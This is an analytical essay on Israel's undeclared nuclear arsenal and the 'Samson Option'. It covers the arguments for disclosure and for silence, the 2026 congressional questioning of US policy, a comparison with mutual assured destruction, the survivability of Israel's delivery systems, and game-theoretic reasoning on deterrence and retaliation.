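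Barnett also objects that some governments can bear far more punishment than Americans assume. Germany and Japan fought on through devastating bombing in the Second World War, and Soviet Russia gave up about a third of its population in a 1918 peace treaty. But Germany and Japan were already at war when the bombing became severe, and continuing a war is a different decision from starting one with such losses in prospect. The people Russia gave up had come under foreign rule, and most of them were still alive. Barnett is still right that nobody should assume an opponent has the same breaking point as they do.

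### Guessing the red line

Opponents have the least information about where Israel's red line is. They can be fairly confident that a nuclear strike on Tel Aviv would cross it and that a single rocket would not. They have to guess about anything in between, because the red lines that Israeli strategists reportedly discussed in the 1960s were never public and may no longer apply.

A wrong guess about when Israel would use nuclear weapons can help or harm Israel. An enemy that thinks the threshold is lower than it is will avoid attacks that Israel would never have answered with nuclear weapons, which gives Israel some extra deterrence. If the enemy thinks the threshold is higher than it is, it may cross it by accident, and then both sides face the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Opacity therefore works better against a cautious opponent than against a risk-taking one, which may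 test how far it can go.

Israeli politicians have made it harder to guess when Israel would use nuclear weapons. In November 2023 a cabinet minister, Amichai Eliyahu, told a radio interviewer that a nuclear strike on Gaza was "one of the possibilities". Hamas had killed many Israelis but could not destroy the state, so an enemy who took Eliyahu at his word would have to conclude that Israel's weapons were not only for last-resort use. Iran seems to have judged that the threshold was high. According to the thirty Democrats' letter, Iranian missiles targeted Dimona during the 2026 war.

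Silence can deter attacks that would plainly destroy Israel, provided enemies also think that enough weapons would survive. A general declaration would add little against such attacks. Silence is much less effective against heavy missile barrages or chemical attacks, but merely admitting that the arsenal exists would not help with those either. To deter them, Israel would have to say something about when it would use the weapons.

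### The case for disclosure

In *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (1982), the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued that Israel should adopt an open nuclear deterrent and withdraw from most of the land it had captured in 1967. He reasoned that a declared deterrent would protect the country better than extra territory. Withdrawal to an agreed border would also support the deterrent, because such a border shows an enemy much more clearly than a disputed one where the danger begins.

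Beres (2026) makes a more limited proposal in *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy*, written in response to a new law that gives each incoming Israeli government 150 days to write a national security strategy. He expects the nuclear part to stay classified, but he wants the government to move gradually towards "selective nuclear disclosure". Israel might reveal, for instance, that its forces are dispersed and hardened against attack, or that missile defences would not make it less willing to retaliate. In JURIST, he adds that the information could leak out without an official announcement.

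He is most persuasive on survivability. An enemy that wrongly believes it can destroy the arsenal on the ground is about the most dangerous enemy Israel could have, and Israel could correct that belief by releasing a little well-chosen information without revealing where the weapons are.

Beres is less convincing when he blames opacity for Iran's willingness to fire conventional missiles at Israel. According to the Democrats' letter, Iran also targeted British bases in Cyprus in 2026, and Britain openly acknowledges its nuclear arsenal. Iran was also at war with the United States, another declared nuclear power. It probably judged that none of these countries would answer conventional missiles with nuclear weapons. Beres also recommends a retaliatory force aimed at cities, though he warns in the same article that enemies may not believe Israel would use "city-busting" weapons. Disclosing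 the arsenal would not solve that problem and might draw attention to it.

### The case for silence

Cohen and Perkovich made the main argument for silence in 2009, when they warned that forcing Israel to end its opacity without a wider regional peace would put unwanted pressure on Egypt and others to seek nuclear weapons. Beres replies that this has no basis in history or logic, because states do whatever they think will help them survive. Egypt's generals would learn nothing new from an admission, so in his view it should not change their plans.

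This reply leaves out domestic politics. A government can live quietly with a neighbour's arsenal as long as nobody forces it to respond, but an official announcement might make silence look like weakness to its own public. American diplomats worried about this in 1975, fearing that a leaked official statement would "have the effect of fact" in the region. Saudi Arabia's behaviour is modest evidence for the same point. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2023 that his country would have to get a bomb if Iran did, yet Saudi Arabia has lived beside Israel's undeclared arsenal for decades. But it may fear Israel less than Iran, in which case a declaration would make little difference.

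Silence also helps Israel avoid trouble with Washington. An American law of 1977 imposes economic and military sanctions on countries that test a nuclear weapon, apart from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT. Gilinsky thinks there is persuasive evidence that Israel tested one in 1979, when an American satellite detected a flash far south of South Africa. Official openness about the arsenal could reopen the question of whether it did. The thirty Democrats offered to deal with any legal consequences through legislation, and Congress has already passed an exemption for India, so the law seems more a political obstacle than a permanent one.

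Finally, silence leaves Israel free not to act. If it had publicly named missile attacks on its cities as a red line, then in 1991, 2025 and 2026 it would have had to choose between using nuclear weapons and showing that it would not carry out its threat. Feldman's and Beres's proposals both carry this risk to the extent that they make the red line more precise. Beres's suggestion of disclosing how well Israel's nuclear forces can survive an attack mostly avoids it.

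Avner Cohen's objection to opacity is mainly that it is undemocratic, and has little to do with whether it deters. In 2006 he and William Burr called the secrecy around Israel's weapons anachronistic and inconsistent with liberal democracy. In Haaretz's *Time for Israel to Drop Nuclear Ambiguity*, Cohen writes that Israelis have always been ignorant of how their country runs its nuclear affairs, and that they had to learn the details of the presidential letters from Entous, an American journalist. Israeli voters cannot debate when their government should be willing to kill perhaps millions of people on their behalf if no official will admit that it could. The former prime minister Ehud Barak made this concern more urgent in 2023 by warning that a messianic dictatorship might gain control of the weapons.

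Cohen's position is in slight tension with his 2009 warning about Egypt, but the two are compatible if Israel chooses when to speak rather than being forced to by Washington. A government could meet his objection by acknowledging the arsenal and letting parliament debate who controls it, while still keeping targets and red lines secret, as other democracies with nuclear weapons do.

### The 2026 exchanges in Congress

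The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 brought the question into American politics. In March Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees, asked a senior State Department official about Israel's nuclear capabilities, and the official said he could not answer. Castro then led the letter of 4 May. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) describes the letter as a rare challenge to the policy by members of Congress. The signatories asked Rubio whether Israel had told American officials of any red lines, whether it had promised not to use nuclear weapons, and what Washington had planned in case Israel used them.

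Castro asked Rubio about the matter in person at a public hearing in June. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio said of Israel and nuclear weapons, according to the Antiwar news site's *Rubio: 'Most of the World Assesses' That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*. He added that Israel had never acknowledged it and that the United States, as a matter of foreign policy, did not discuss it that way either. This was unusually frank, although he was describing other people's assessment rather than his government's. He suggested continuing in private, according to an Al Jazeera report in the Grenada Chronicle.

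Castro complained that "we don't know what their red lines are" while American forces were fighting alongside Israel's. He told CNN in November that the policy of ambiguity had become "reckless and dangerous". An ally at war has a strong practical reason to know Israel's red lines. American troops in the region could be exposed to fallout or retaliation, and their commanders cannot plan for an event that their government will not discuss. But the administration may know Israel's thinking even though Rubio refused to answer in public.

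Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an open Israeli announcement might lead other countries in the region to follow, and that a runaway arms race there would be bad for the United States. This is a reasonable case against public acknowledgement, but it does not apply to Castro's point about the red line, which Israel could explain privately to American leaders without announcing anything to Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

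In early November 2026 the official position had not changed. The State Department told CNN that it does not comment publicly on such reports, and neither the White House nor the Israeli prime minister's office responded. But the incentives may be changing. Trump said that month that the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year, which would leave Israel with less American aid to lose by speaking openly.

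## How the threat differs from mutual assured destruction

Unlike mutual assured destruction, the Samson Option has to deter conventional attack, because Israel's regional enemies have no nuclear weapons but Israel could still be destroyed in a conventional war. Israel has also never said what it would destroy with nuclear weapons, or when, whereas during the Cold War the American defence secretary told Congress what share of the Soviet population and industry his forces should be able to destroy in retaliation.

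### McNamara's criterion

Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, needed a way to decide how many nuclear weapons were enough. McGeorge Bundy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), recalled that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would accept that number, not because he could show the country needed it. The air force wanted from 2,400 to 10,000.

McNamara's standard was "assured destruction", which *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), a memorandum to the president, defines as a clear and convincing ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even if the attacker strikes first. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a Pentagon synopsis of his views, describes the aim more bluntly as being able to destroy the attacker "as a viable society".

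For assured destruction, McNamara at first wanted to be able to kill 25 to 30% of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered the figures to 20 to 25% of the population, or roughly 50 to 60 million people, and half of industry. The death figures covered only immediate effects, not later deaths from hunger and disease. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject, he used such figures in his annual statements to Congress, and people debated them openly at the time.

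The percentages came largely from the point at which additional warheads would do little more damage. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). A hundred one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 15% of the Soviet population and destroy 59% of industry. With 400, the figures rose to 30% and 76%. Another 400 would add nine points to the deaths and only one to the industrial damage. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said 400 weapons would kill over a third of the population and destroy half of industry. Both sets of figures put the requirement in the hundreds, when American forces on alert carried more than 2,000 warheads.

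Nobody had evidence that the prospect of losing 20% of their people would deter Soviet leaders if losing 10% would not. The assured destruction criterion worked better as a limit on the air force's requests for missiles than as a description of what Soviet leaders feared.

### How the destruction became mutual

McNamara also wanted to limit the damage to the United States if deterrence failed. This became harder as the Soviet Union put more missiles in silos and submarines. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he considered trying to keep American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, whatever the Soviets built in response, but rejected this as very expensive and probably infeasible.

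By the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had about the same number of land-based intercontinental missiles. McNamara had already said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States with a first strike. The United States could not disarm the Soviet Union either, so each could destroy the other whoever fired first. Donald Brennan, a strategist who thought this was a terrible way to defend a country, popularised the acronym MAD to mock it.

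Mutual assured destruction describes a situation more than a plan. American war planners kept aiming many of their weapons at Soviet forces, and the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first to protect western Europe from a Soviet invasion.

### Why mutual vulnerability looked stable

The idea that both sides might be safer if neither could escape retaliation predates nuclear missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* traces it to *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), in which the American strategist Bernard Brodie and his co-authors argued that neither country could feel reasonably safe unless an atomic attack was certain to bring devastating retaliation.

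A short calculation shows why. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that its opponent is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers harm H. If it strikes first, it suffers only the retaliation from whatever the opponent has left, R. Striking first means less expected harm when

q > R / H

Under MAD, a government that strikes first suffers nearly as much harm from retaliation as it would from being attacked first. If the harm is 95 in the first case and 100 in the second, the government gains from striking first only if it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If it could destroy most of the opponent's weapons and so reduce the harm from retaliation to 10, it would gain from striking first once it put the chance of an attack at just over 10%. The opponent can make the same calculation, which makes it more likely to attack and gives the government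 more reason to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

This reasoning makes some defensive weapons look dangerous. A shield over American cities would reduce R for the United States and might convince Moscow that Washington was preparing to strike first. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles to two small sites each. Israel, by contrast, has built several layers of missile defence. It has never accepted that its cities should be open to attack for the sake of a stable balance.

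### The two threats side by side

| | MAD | Samson Option |
|---|---|---|
| Who can destroy whom | Each side can destroy the other | Israel can devastate regional enemies that have no nuclear weapons |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | The approaching destruction of the state, possibly by conventional defeat |
| Kind of use | Second strike | First use, unless an enemy has used nuclear weapons |
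| Arsenal | Tens of thousands of warheads each at their peaks | About 90 warheads |
| Territory | About 22 million km² (Soviet Union) and 9 million km² (United States) | About 22,000 km² |
| Public statement | Figures in annual statements to Congress | None |
| Defence of cities | Restricted by treaty from 1972 | Several layers |

Much of the remaining difference comes from the size of the territory. The Soviet Union was about a thousand times as large as Israel, and no conventional army was likely to overrun either superpower. Each superpower could also spread its missile silos across a continent. Israel is about 15 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, north of Tel Aviv, so a conventional breakthrough could threaten the whole country within days. A last-resort threat therefore has to cover conventional invasion as well as nuclear attack.

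The difference in arsenal size matters less. Ninety Israeli warheads, probably much less powerful than the one-megaton weapons in Enthoven and Smith's estimates, could not have met McNamara's criterion against the Soviet Union. But Israel's regional enemies are far smaller, and their people live closer together. Tehran alone has about a tenth of Iran's population.

Even Iran was still "pre-nuclear" in June 2026, according to an article from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute. Any Israeli nuclear strike on Iran would therefore be first use, even if Iran had fired nerve gas at Tel Aviv. Beres ruled out the Samson threat against Hamas and Hezbollah in 2024, but he wrote in JURIST in March 2026 that nuclear weapons could also help deter armed groups and alliances between them and states.

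Using nuclear weapons first is hard to reconcile with Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Even under Rabin's narrow definition of "introduce", exploding one over an invading army would surely count. Taken literally, the promise rules out the Samson Option against every enemy Israel now has in the region, although a government facing destruction would hardly feel bound by it.

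In one respect, Israel's threat is easier to believe than the American threat to use nuclear weapons first to defend western Europe. The Soviet Union could have retaliated by destroying American cities, whereas a non-nuclear enemy could not retaliate that way against Israel unless a nuclear-armed ally stepped in. Israel would still suffer badly from fallout close to home (Damascus is about 60 kilometres from the Golan Heights) and the loss of almost every friend it had.

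### Having bombs is not enough

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that a country deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one, and that this ability is much harder to acquire than a stock of bombs. Many Americans in the 1950s assumed that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter a Soviet attack, but Wohlstetter had studied American bomber bases and found that a surprise attack could destroy much of the bomber force on the ground.

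Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, and receive an order to retaliate from leaders who can still give one. Its aircraft or missiles must then have the range to reach the enemy, get through enemy defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters. Failing at any one makes the force ineffective. For example, a missile deep in a mountain can survive the attack, but it is useless if everyone who can order its launch is dead.

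The ability of Israel's nuclear weapons to survive a first strike matters most against a nuclear-armed enemy, because a conventional strike is a much weaker, though not negligible, threat to hardened sites. Iranian ballistic missiles hit Nevatim air base in October 2024, and Israel said they damaged no aircraft.

### Israel's aircraft, missiles and submarines

Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published the latest public inventory in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 10 November 2026. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) brought it to wider attention on 25 November, and Israel National News' *Study* (2026) gives more detail. The press could cover it even in Israel, where the military censor cleared a long summary by the news site ynet, *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("New circular structure at Dimona", 2026).

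The figures in this table are from Kristensen and Korda, and most are uncertain.

| System | Possible nuclear launchers | Range | Main weakness in a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16I aircraft | 25 | 1,600 km | Known air bases |
| F-15 aircraft | 25 | 4,450 km | Known air bases |
| Jericho II and III missiles | 50 | 1,500–4,000 km | Concentration before dispersal |
| Popeye Turbo cruise missiles on submarines | 20 | Probably under 1,500 km | Submarines in port |

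Aircraft are the most flexible part of Israel's nuclear force, since a government can send them up in a crisis and call them back. But an attacker knows where the runways are, and Israel would first have to bring the warheads out of storage. The F-16I's range is about the distance from Tel Aviv to Tehran, so a pilot would need to refuel to get home. Israel plans to have about 100 F-35s. The United States has given the F-35 a nuclear role, but that does not show that Israel has.

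The aircraft that would carry Israel's nuclear weapons also fight its conventional wars. Kristensen and Korda warn that such dual-capable systems can turn a conventional war nuclear by accident. An enemy might bomb an Israeli air base just to stop air raids, and Israel might mistake the attack for an attempt to destroy its nuclear force.

Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate that Israel has up to 50 Jericho missiles and 25 to 50 mobile launchers, according to Israel National News. The Jericho III's range of more than 4,000 kilometres would cover all of Iran and Pakistan and reach Moscow. NTI puts the range at 4,800 to 6,500 kilometres. Long range helps to deter distant enemies but doesn't protect the missiles from attack. Mobile launchers make the missiles more likely to survive, provided that they have left their base in time. Analysts think the main base is Sdot Micha, west of Jerusalem,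 where a successful surprise attack could hit much of the missile force before it dispersed.

Submarines are the hardest part of Israel's nuclear force to destroy, but their nuclear role is also the least certain. Israel has six German-built Dolphin-class boats. Kristensen and Korda report that five of them each have four wide torpedo tubes (650 millimetres instead of the standard 533), which could launch a large nuclear-armed cruise missile. The sixth, the Drakon, appears to have vertical launch tubes for missiles that nobody outside has identified. These tubes do not prove that the boats carry nuclear weapons, and in 2018 SIPRI noted that German and Israeli officials had consistently denied reports that they do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, finds no solid evidence of nuclear missiles on the boats and doubts that Israel could always keep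 one nuclear-armed boat at sea.

Tehran is about 1,500 kilometres from the eastern Mediterranean, at or beyond the cruise missile's estimated range. A Dolphin in the Mediterranean could hit western Iran but perhaps not the capital. To threaten Tehran with more confidence, it would have to sail to the waters south of Iran, a long trip for a diesel-electric submarine. Three larger Dakar-class submarines should begin replacing the oldest Dolphins in the early 2030s.

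Missile defences help the other forces survive. Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets, David's Sling intercepts larger missiles, and Arrow-2 and Arrow-3 intercept ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere or above it. If these systems protect a storage site or an air base, an attacker has to send more missiles and is less certain of destroying it.

### How one submarine changes the odds

Suppose that Israel keeps all its nuclear weapons at five sites and that an attacker has a 0.9 probability of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying everything is

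0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Now add one nuclear-armed submarine at sea, with a 5% chance that the attacker finds and sinks it in time. The chance of losing everything falls to

0.9⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 3%

Even without the submarine, there is a 41% chance that some of Israel's nuclear force would survive an attack. That is well above the 9% chance of retaliation needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example, but deterrence also depends on whether the attacker expects Israel's surviving leaders to retaliate. If the attacker thinks they would do so only one time in five, the overall chance of retaliation is about 8% without the submarine, just below the 9% threshold, and 19% with it, well above the threshold.

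Defences can have a similar effect. If interceptors cut the attacker's chance of destroying each site from 90% to 45%, the chance of losing all five would drop to about 2%.

All these figures assume that each site's survival is independent of the others', but real sites share weaknesses. A spy who obtains one list of storage bunkers may expose all five, and a large enough salvo could exhaust the interceptors protecting several sites. In the extreme case, where either all the sites survive or none do, the chance of losing all five is 90% instead of 59%.

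A strike on the leadership could also prevent the submarine from retaliating. If there is a 10% chance that the strike kills or cuts off everyone able to order retaliation, the chance of no retaliation is at least 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, that chance rises from 3% to about 13%.

The largest gap in the submarine's protection may be the time it spends in port. If it is at sea half the time and certain to be lost in harbour, the average chance of losing everything is about 31%. But an attacker can watch the harbour and strike while the submarine is there, which raises the chance back to 59%. Britain avoids this by always keeping a submarine on patrol. Israel may rely on sending submarines out when a crisis begins, which would work only with some warning.

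Nobody outside Israel seems to know where it keeps its submarines' nuclear warheads. If they are in storage ashore, as the rest of the arsenal appears to be, a submarine on an ordinary peacetime patrol adds nothing to Israel's nuclear deterrent.

### If a regional enemy had the bomb

Of Israel's enemies, Iran is the most likely to raise the question. PIR Center's *The Roar of the Lone Lion* (2026) points out that Netanyahu has said for three decades that Iran is on the threshold of nuclear weapons, often only weeks away. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports in the SIPRI yearbook that in May 2025 Iran had 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about nine weapons if enriched further. In March 2026, after the American and Israeli attacks, that material was not under international inspection.

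Steven Rosen argued in *A Stable System of Mutual Nuclear Deterrence in the Arab-Israeli Conflict* (American Political Science Review, 1977) that nuclear weapons on both sides could produce a stable balance between Israel and its Arab opponents. As in mutual assured destruction, if each side can retaliate after a first strike, neither gains by starting a nuclear war, however much they hate each other.

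One objection is that warning would be very short. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States but only about 12 minutes from Iran to Israel, and less from closer countries. A government with 12 minutes may launch on a false alarm. This objection is serious for forces that must fire before the attack lands, but much weaker if a submarine can fire afterwards, because leaders who know the submarine will survive do not need to decide in 12 minutes.

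Critics also point to Israel's small territory. A few nuclear weapons on the Tel Aviv area could end Israel as a functioning state, whereas Israel would need many more to do the same to Iran. An Iranian leader might conclude that Iran could survive an exchange and Israel could not. But deterrence does not require equal damage. Losing Tehran and several other cities would outweigh almost anything Iran could gain, even if Iran survived in some form.

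The pressure to strike first is the hardest objection to answer, at least for the early years. A new nuclear state would have a few weapons in a few places, and Israel would probably know about some of them. If the enemy kept its weapons at five sites and Israel had a 90% chance of destroying each, Israel would have a 59% chance of destroying them all. If even one surviving weapon would do as much harm as a full attack, Israel's expected loss after striking first would be 41% of its loss from a full attack. Israel would then reduce its expected losses by striking first once it thought an attack more than 41% likely. The enemy would know this and might fire early or give local commanders the authority to fire. Rosen's balance may be stable once both sides have secure forces, but this danger would remain until then.

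Israel has tried to stop its rivals from getting nuclear weapons rather than test his claim. It bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and has attacked Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025.

A nuclear-armed enemy would also weaken the Samson Option as a threat against conventional invasion, because the invader could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons if Israel used them first. Israel's position would be closer to that of the Cold War United States, which had to convince Moscow that it would risk its own cities to stop Soviet tanks. Strategists call a related danger the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict in decades in May 2025, and Kristensen and Korda note that Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani bases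 thought to have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. Their restraint mildly supports Rosen's view, but the conflict gives little reason to hope that nuclear weapons would bring peace.

Beres worries that a nuclear contest would spread beyond two countries, since Sunni Arab states might acquire nuclear weapons and form a new coalition against Israel. Under MAD, each of the two main players could usually assume that an incoming missile came from the other. If three or four nuclear states were within a few minutes' missile flight of Israel, its leaders might not know whom to retaliate against.

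### Whether arsenals can stay hidden

Most of these arguments depend on whether a state can hide enough weapons to retaliate. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that once both sides have second-strike forces, having more or better weapons gives neither a useful advantage, because the side that is ahead can still lose its cities. An attacker would have to be almost certain of finding every weapon, and no sane leader would trust a plan that had to work perfectly the first time.

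Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think attackers are now closer to being certain that a first strike would destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they estimate that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance by 2017. For submarine missiles, the figure rose from 9% to 80%. They argue that radar satellites, drones and faster data processing are also making hidden weapons easier to find. A state that relied on hiding its mobile missiles in the 1980s may now need another way to protect them.

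Better sensors threaten a small arsenal much more than a large one. If an attacker's chance of destroying each site rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of destroying all five sites in a small arsenal rises from 59% to 95%. Against 50 independent sites, a 99% chance per site gives only about a 61% chance of destroying them all. Lieber and Press are therefore more persuasive about states such as North Korea than about Russia, where Jervis's argument still seems strong.

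Artificial intelligence could help an attacker sort through satellite images and sonar recordings faster than human analysts can. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would end secure retaliation any time soon, because an attacker would still have to locate and destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at almost the same moment, while the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. It is hard to see how governments have used AI so far. Kristensen and Korda write that it now contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it is used mostly for support work such as predicting maintenance and routine monitoring.

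The war of June 2025 was a fairly good test of whether an air force can find and destroy mobile missiles. Israeli aircraft flew over much of Iran with little opposition, and Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, but Iran was still firing in the last hours before the ceasefire. Destroying half the launchers is a great success in a conventional war, but against a nuclear force of the same size it would have been a catastrophe, because the remaining launchers could still fire. This is close to what Jervis predicted.

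Iran is far less able than Israel to search enemy territory from the air, so Israel's mobile launchers and submarines are probably safe from it for now. Israel's fixed sites are easier to find. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle used satellite images to follow excavation and access tunnels at Dimona, as well as upgrades at facilities linked to the missile force. If two researchers can do that from an office in the United States, Israel cannot count on its bunkers staying hidden from a hostile government. But the researchers could only measure the new circular structure beside the reactor, not say what it was for, and an attacker looking for 90 warheads would have the same difficulty telling which bunkers were empty.

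## Why carry out the threat once deterrence has failed

Suppose that an enemy has destroyed most of Israel's cities and that one Israeli submarine at sea still carries nuclear missiles. Firing them would kill many people in the enemy's country and would not bring back anyone killed in Israel. The threat of retaliation was supposed to prevent the attack and has already failed. An attacker that expects Israel's surviving leaders to reason this way may expect no retaliation, in which case the threat will not deter it.

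### Solving the problem backwards

Game theorists treat this as a game with two moves. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and if it does, the defender chooses whether to give in or retaliate. As in the earlier example, the attacker gains 10 if the defender gives in, loses 100 if the defender retaliates, and gets 0 if it doesn't attack. The defender gets 0 if there is no attack, −90 if it gives in after one, and −100 if it retaliates. Retaliating is slightly worse than giving in because it could provoke a second attack on the survivors or lead other countries to refuse them help. It also uses up the weapons, which may be all the survivors have left to bargain with.

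The way to solve such a game is to start from the last move, a method called backward induction:

1. After an attack, the defender compares −90 with −100 and gives in.
2. The attacker foresees this, compares a gain of 10 with a gain of nothing, and attacks.

The defender ends up with a payoff of −90, even though its weapons could have inflicted a loss on the attacker ten times as large as the attacker's gain. Nothing the defender said beforehand would have helped, because the attacker considers what the defender will prefer when the time comes to carry out the threat. The result changes if the defender has different preferences, or if the attacker is unsure what they are.

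| Kind of defender | Giving in | Retaliating | Defender's choice | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | −90 | −100 | Gives in | Attacks |
| Nothing left to lose | −100 | −100 | Could do either | Depends on its guess |
| Values revenge at 15 | −90 | −85 | Retaliates | Holds back |
| Calculating or vengeful, and the attacker cannot tell which | −90 | −100 or −85 | Depends on the kind | Holds back if the chance of a vengeful defender is above 9% |

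A defender with nothing left to lose has no reason either to give in or to retaliate. Its choice could depend on something that would normally be too small to matter, such as anger, a standing order or a feeling of duty to the dead. If the attacker can only treat that choice as a coin toss, it faces a 50% chance of retaliation, far above the 9% needed to deter it.

An attacker's doubt strengthens a weak threat even more. A government that would give in can still be safe if the attacker thinks there is at least a one in ten chance that it would take revenge. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats this uncertainty about the opponent's resolve as central to deterrence.

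Aambø models a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate, but the same arithmetic applies to a cabinet. Suppose four ministers survive and each has a 50% chance of voting to retaliate. If all four must agree, the chance of retaliation is about 6%, which is too low to deter the attacker. If three votes are enough, it is 31%, and if any one minister can give the order, it is 94%, but one mistaken minister could then start a nuclear war over a false alarm. In Aambø's simulations of a four-member coalition, a majority rule usually gave the best balance between failing to deter and retaliating by mistake. The model assumes that members decide independently, whereas real ministers would talk to each other, and one determined person might sway the rest.

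### Why the stake matters

The argument that a defender has nothing left to lose applies much better to a last-resort threat than to a threat over something smaller, because when the state itself is at stake, giving in is nearly as bad as anything that could follow. If the enemy has taken only a border district, giving in might be worth −20, while nuclear retaliation could still lead to a disaster worth −100. A desire for revenge worth 15 would no longer be enough to make retaliation the better choice. It would have to be worth more than 80, and few attackers would believe that a government with a country still to run valued revenge that highly.

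The desire for a reputation for hitting back is a stronger motive after a small loss than after a state's destruction, because only a state that survives can benefit from the reputation. A state that loses a border district, for example, may gain from showing future enemies that it retaliates. This is a good reason for conventional reprisals, but it seems too weak to justify nuclear ones over a small loss.

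The 2026 war is a rough illustration of a state holding back while it still had a great deal to lose. Beres (2026) warned in *Israel and the Nuclear Threat* that an attack on the Dimona reactor could lead Israel to escalate to nuclear war, even if the attacker had no nuclear weapons and the strike released little radiation. Iran targeted Dimona with missiles during the war, but Israel's survival was not in question, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

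A country as a whole probably always has something left to lose. Even a nuclear attack that ended Israel as a functioning state would probably leave millions of people alive, and retaliation could expose them to another attack. But the people deciding whether to retaliate may see it differently. Submarine officers whose families have died in Tel Aviv, for example, may feel that they have nothing left to protect.

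An attacker that understood this logic would also try to leave the defender something to lose. It might destroy air bases and missile sites, spare the cities, and offer terms before the defender had decided what to do. Or it might take territory in small steps, none of which was worth a nuclear war. A last-resort threat is therefore weakest against an enemy that deliberately limits its attacks.

### First use comes earlier

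A state that is losing a conventional war but still exists may be able to save itself by using nuclear weapons, so it does not need a motive like revenge. But it may hesitate because it still has something to lose.

Suppose that the invader has no nuclear weapons. Defeat is worth −90 to the defender. If it uses nuclear weapons and this stops the invasion, the result is −40, because of the war dead, the fallout and the loss of its friends abroad. If it uses them and the invasion goes on, the result is −100. When defeat is otherwise certain, nuclear use is the better choice if its chance of success, s, satisfies

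−40s − 100(1 − s) > −90

which works out at s > 1/6, or about 17%. A perfectly cold government could make this threat and mean it.

Before defeat is certain, the government has a reason to wait. Suppose that holding off the invader with conventional forces would be worth −20, and that nuclear use has an even chance of success, which makes it worth −70. Fighting on conventionally is then better as long as the army has more than about a 29% chance of holding. But waiting is also risky, because nuclear weapons are much harder to use effectively once the invader is among the defender's own towns, as Israeli strategists noticed in the 1960s. If the chance of success drops to 10%, nuclear use is worth −94 and the government does better to accept defeat. First use may make sense for only a few days, and a government hoping for better news from the front could easily miss them.

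Nobody could calculate these chances in the middle of a battle. Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) says Israel's nuclear threat comes after every form of conventional deterrence has failed, and calls the question of how many forms must fail first "logically unanswerable".

If the invader also has nuclear weapons, it would strike back, so even a successful first use might end at −95 instead of −40. Accepting defeat at −90 would then be better, whatever the chance of stopping the invasion. The threat of first use would have the same problem as the threat of a second strike, and the defender would again need anger, or the enemy's doubt, to make it believable.

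### Gauthier and Kavka

Philosophers have argued over whether the backward reasoning is right. David Gauthier, best known for trying to derive morality from rational choice, rejected it in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He thought a rational person should judge whole plans rather than single acts, so if intending to retaliate is the best plan available, acting on that intention is also rational when deterrence fails.

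The payoffs in the game can make the plan look very good. Suppose the enemy can tell a real intention from a bluff, and the chance of an attack is 50% if the defender does not intend to retaliate and 5% if it does. The defender can then expect −45 (half of −90) without the intention and −5 (a twentieth of −100) with it. The intention is worth having whenever it cuts the chance of attack by more than a tenth, say from 50% to below 45%. Gauthier argued that only an agent that really would retaliate can have this advantage, and that it therefore makes no sense to call such an agent irrational in the rare case where it has to retaliate.

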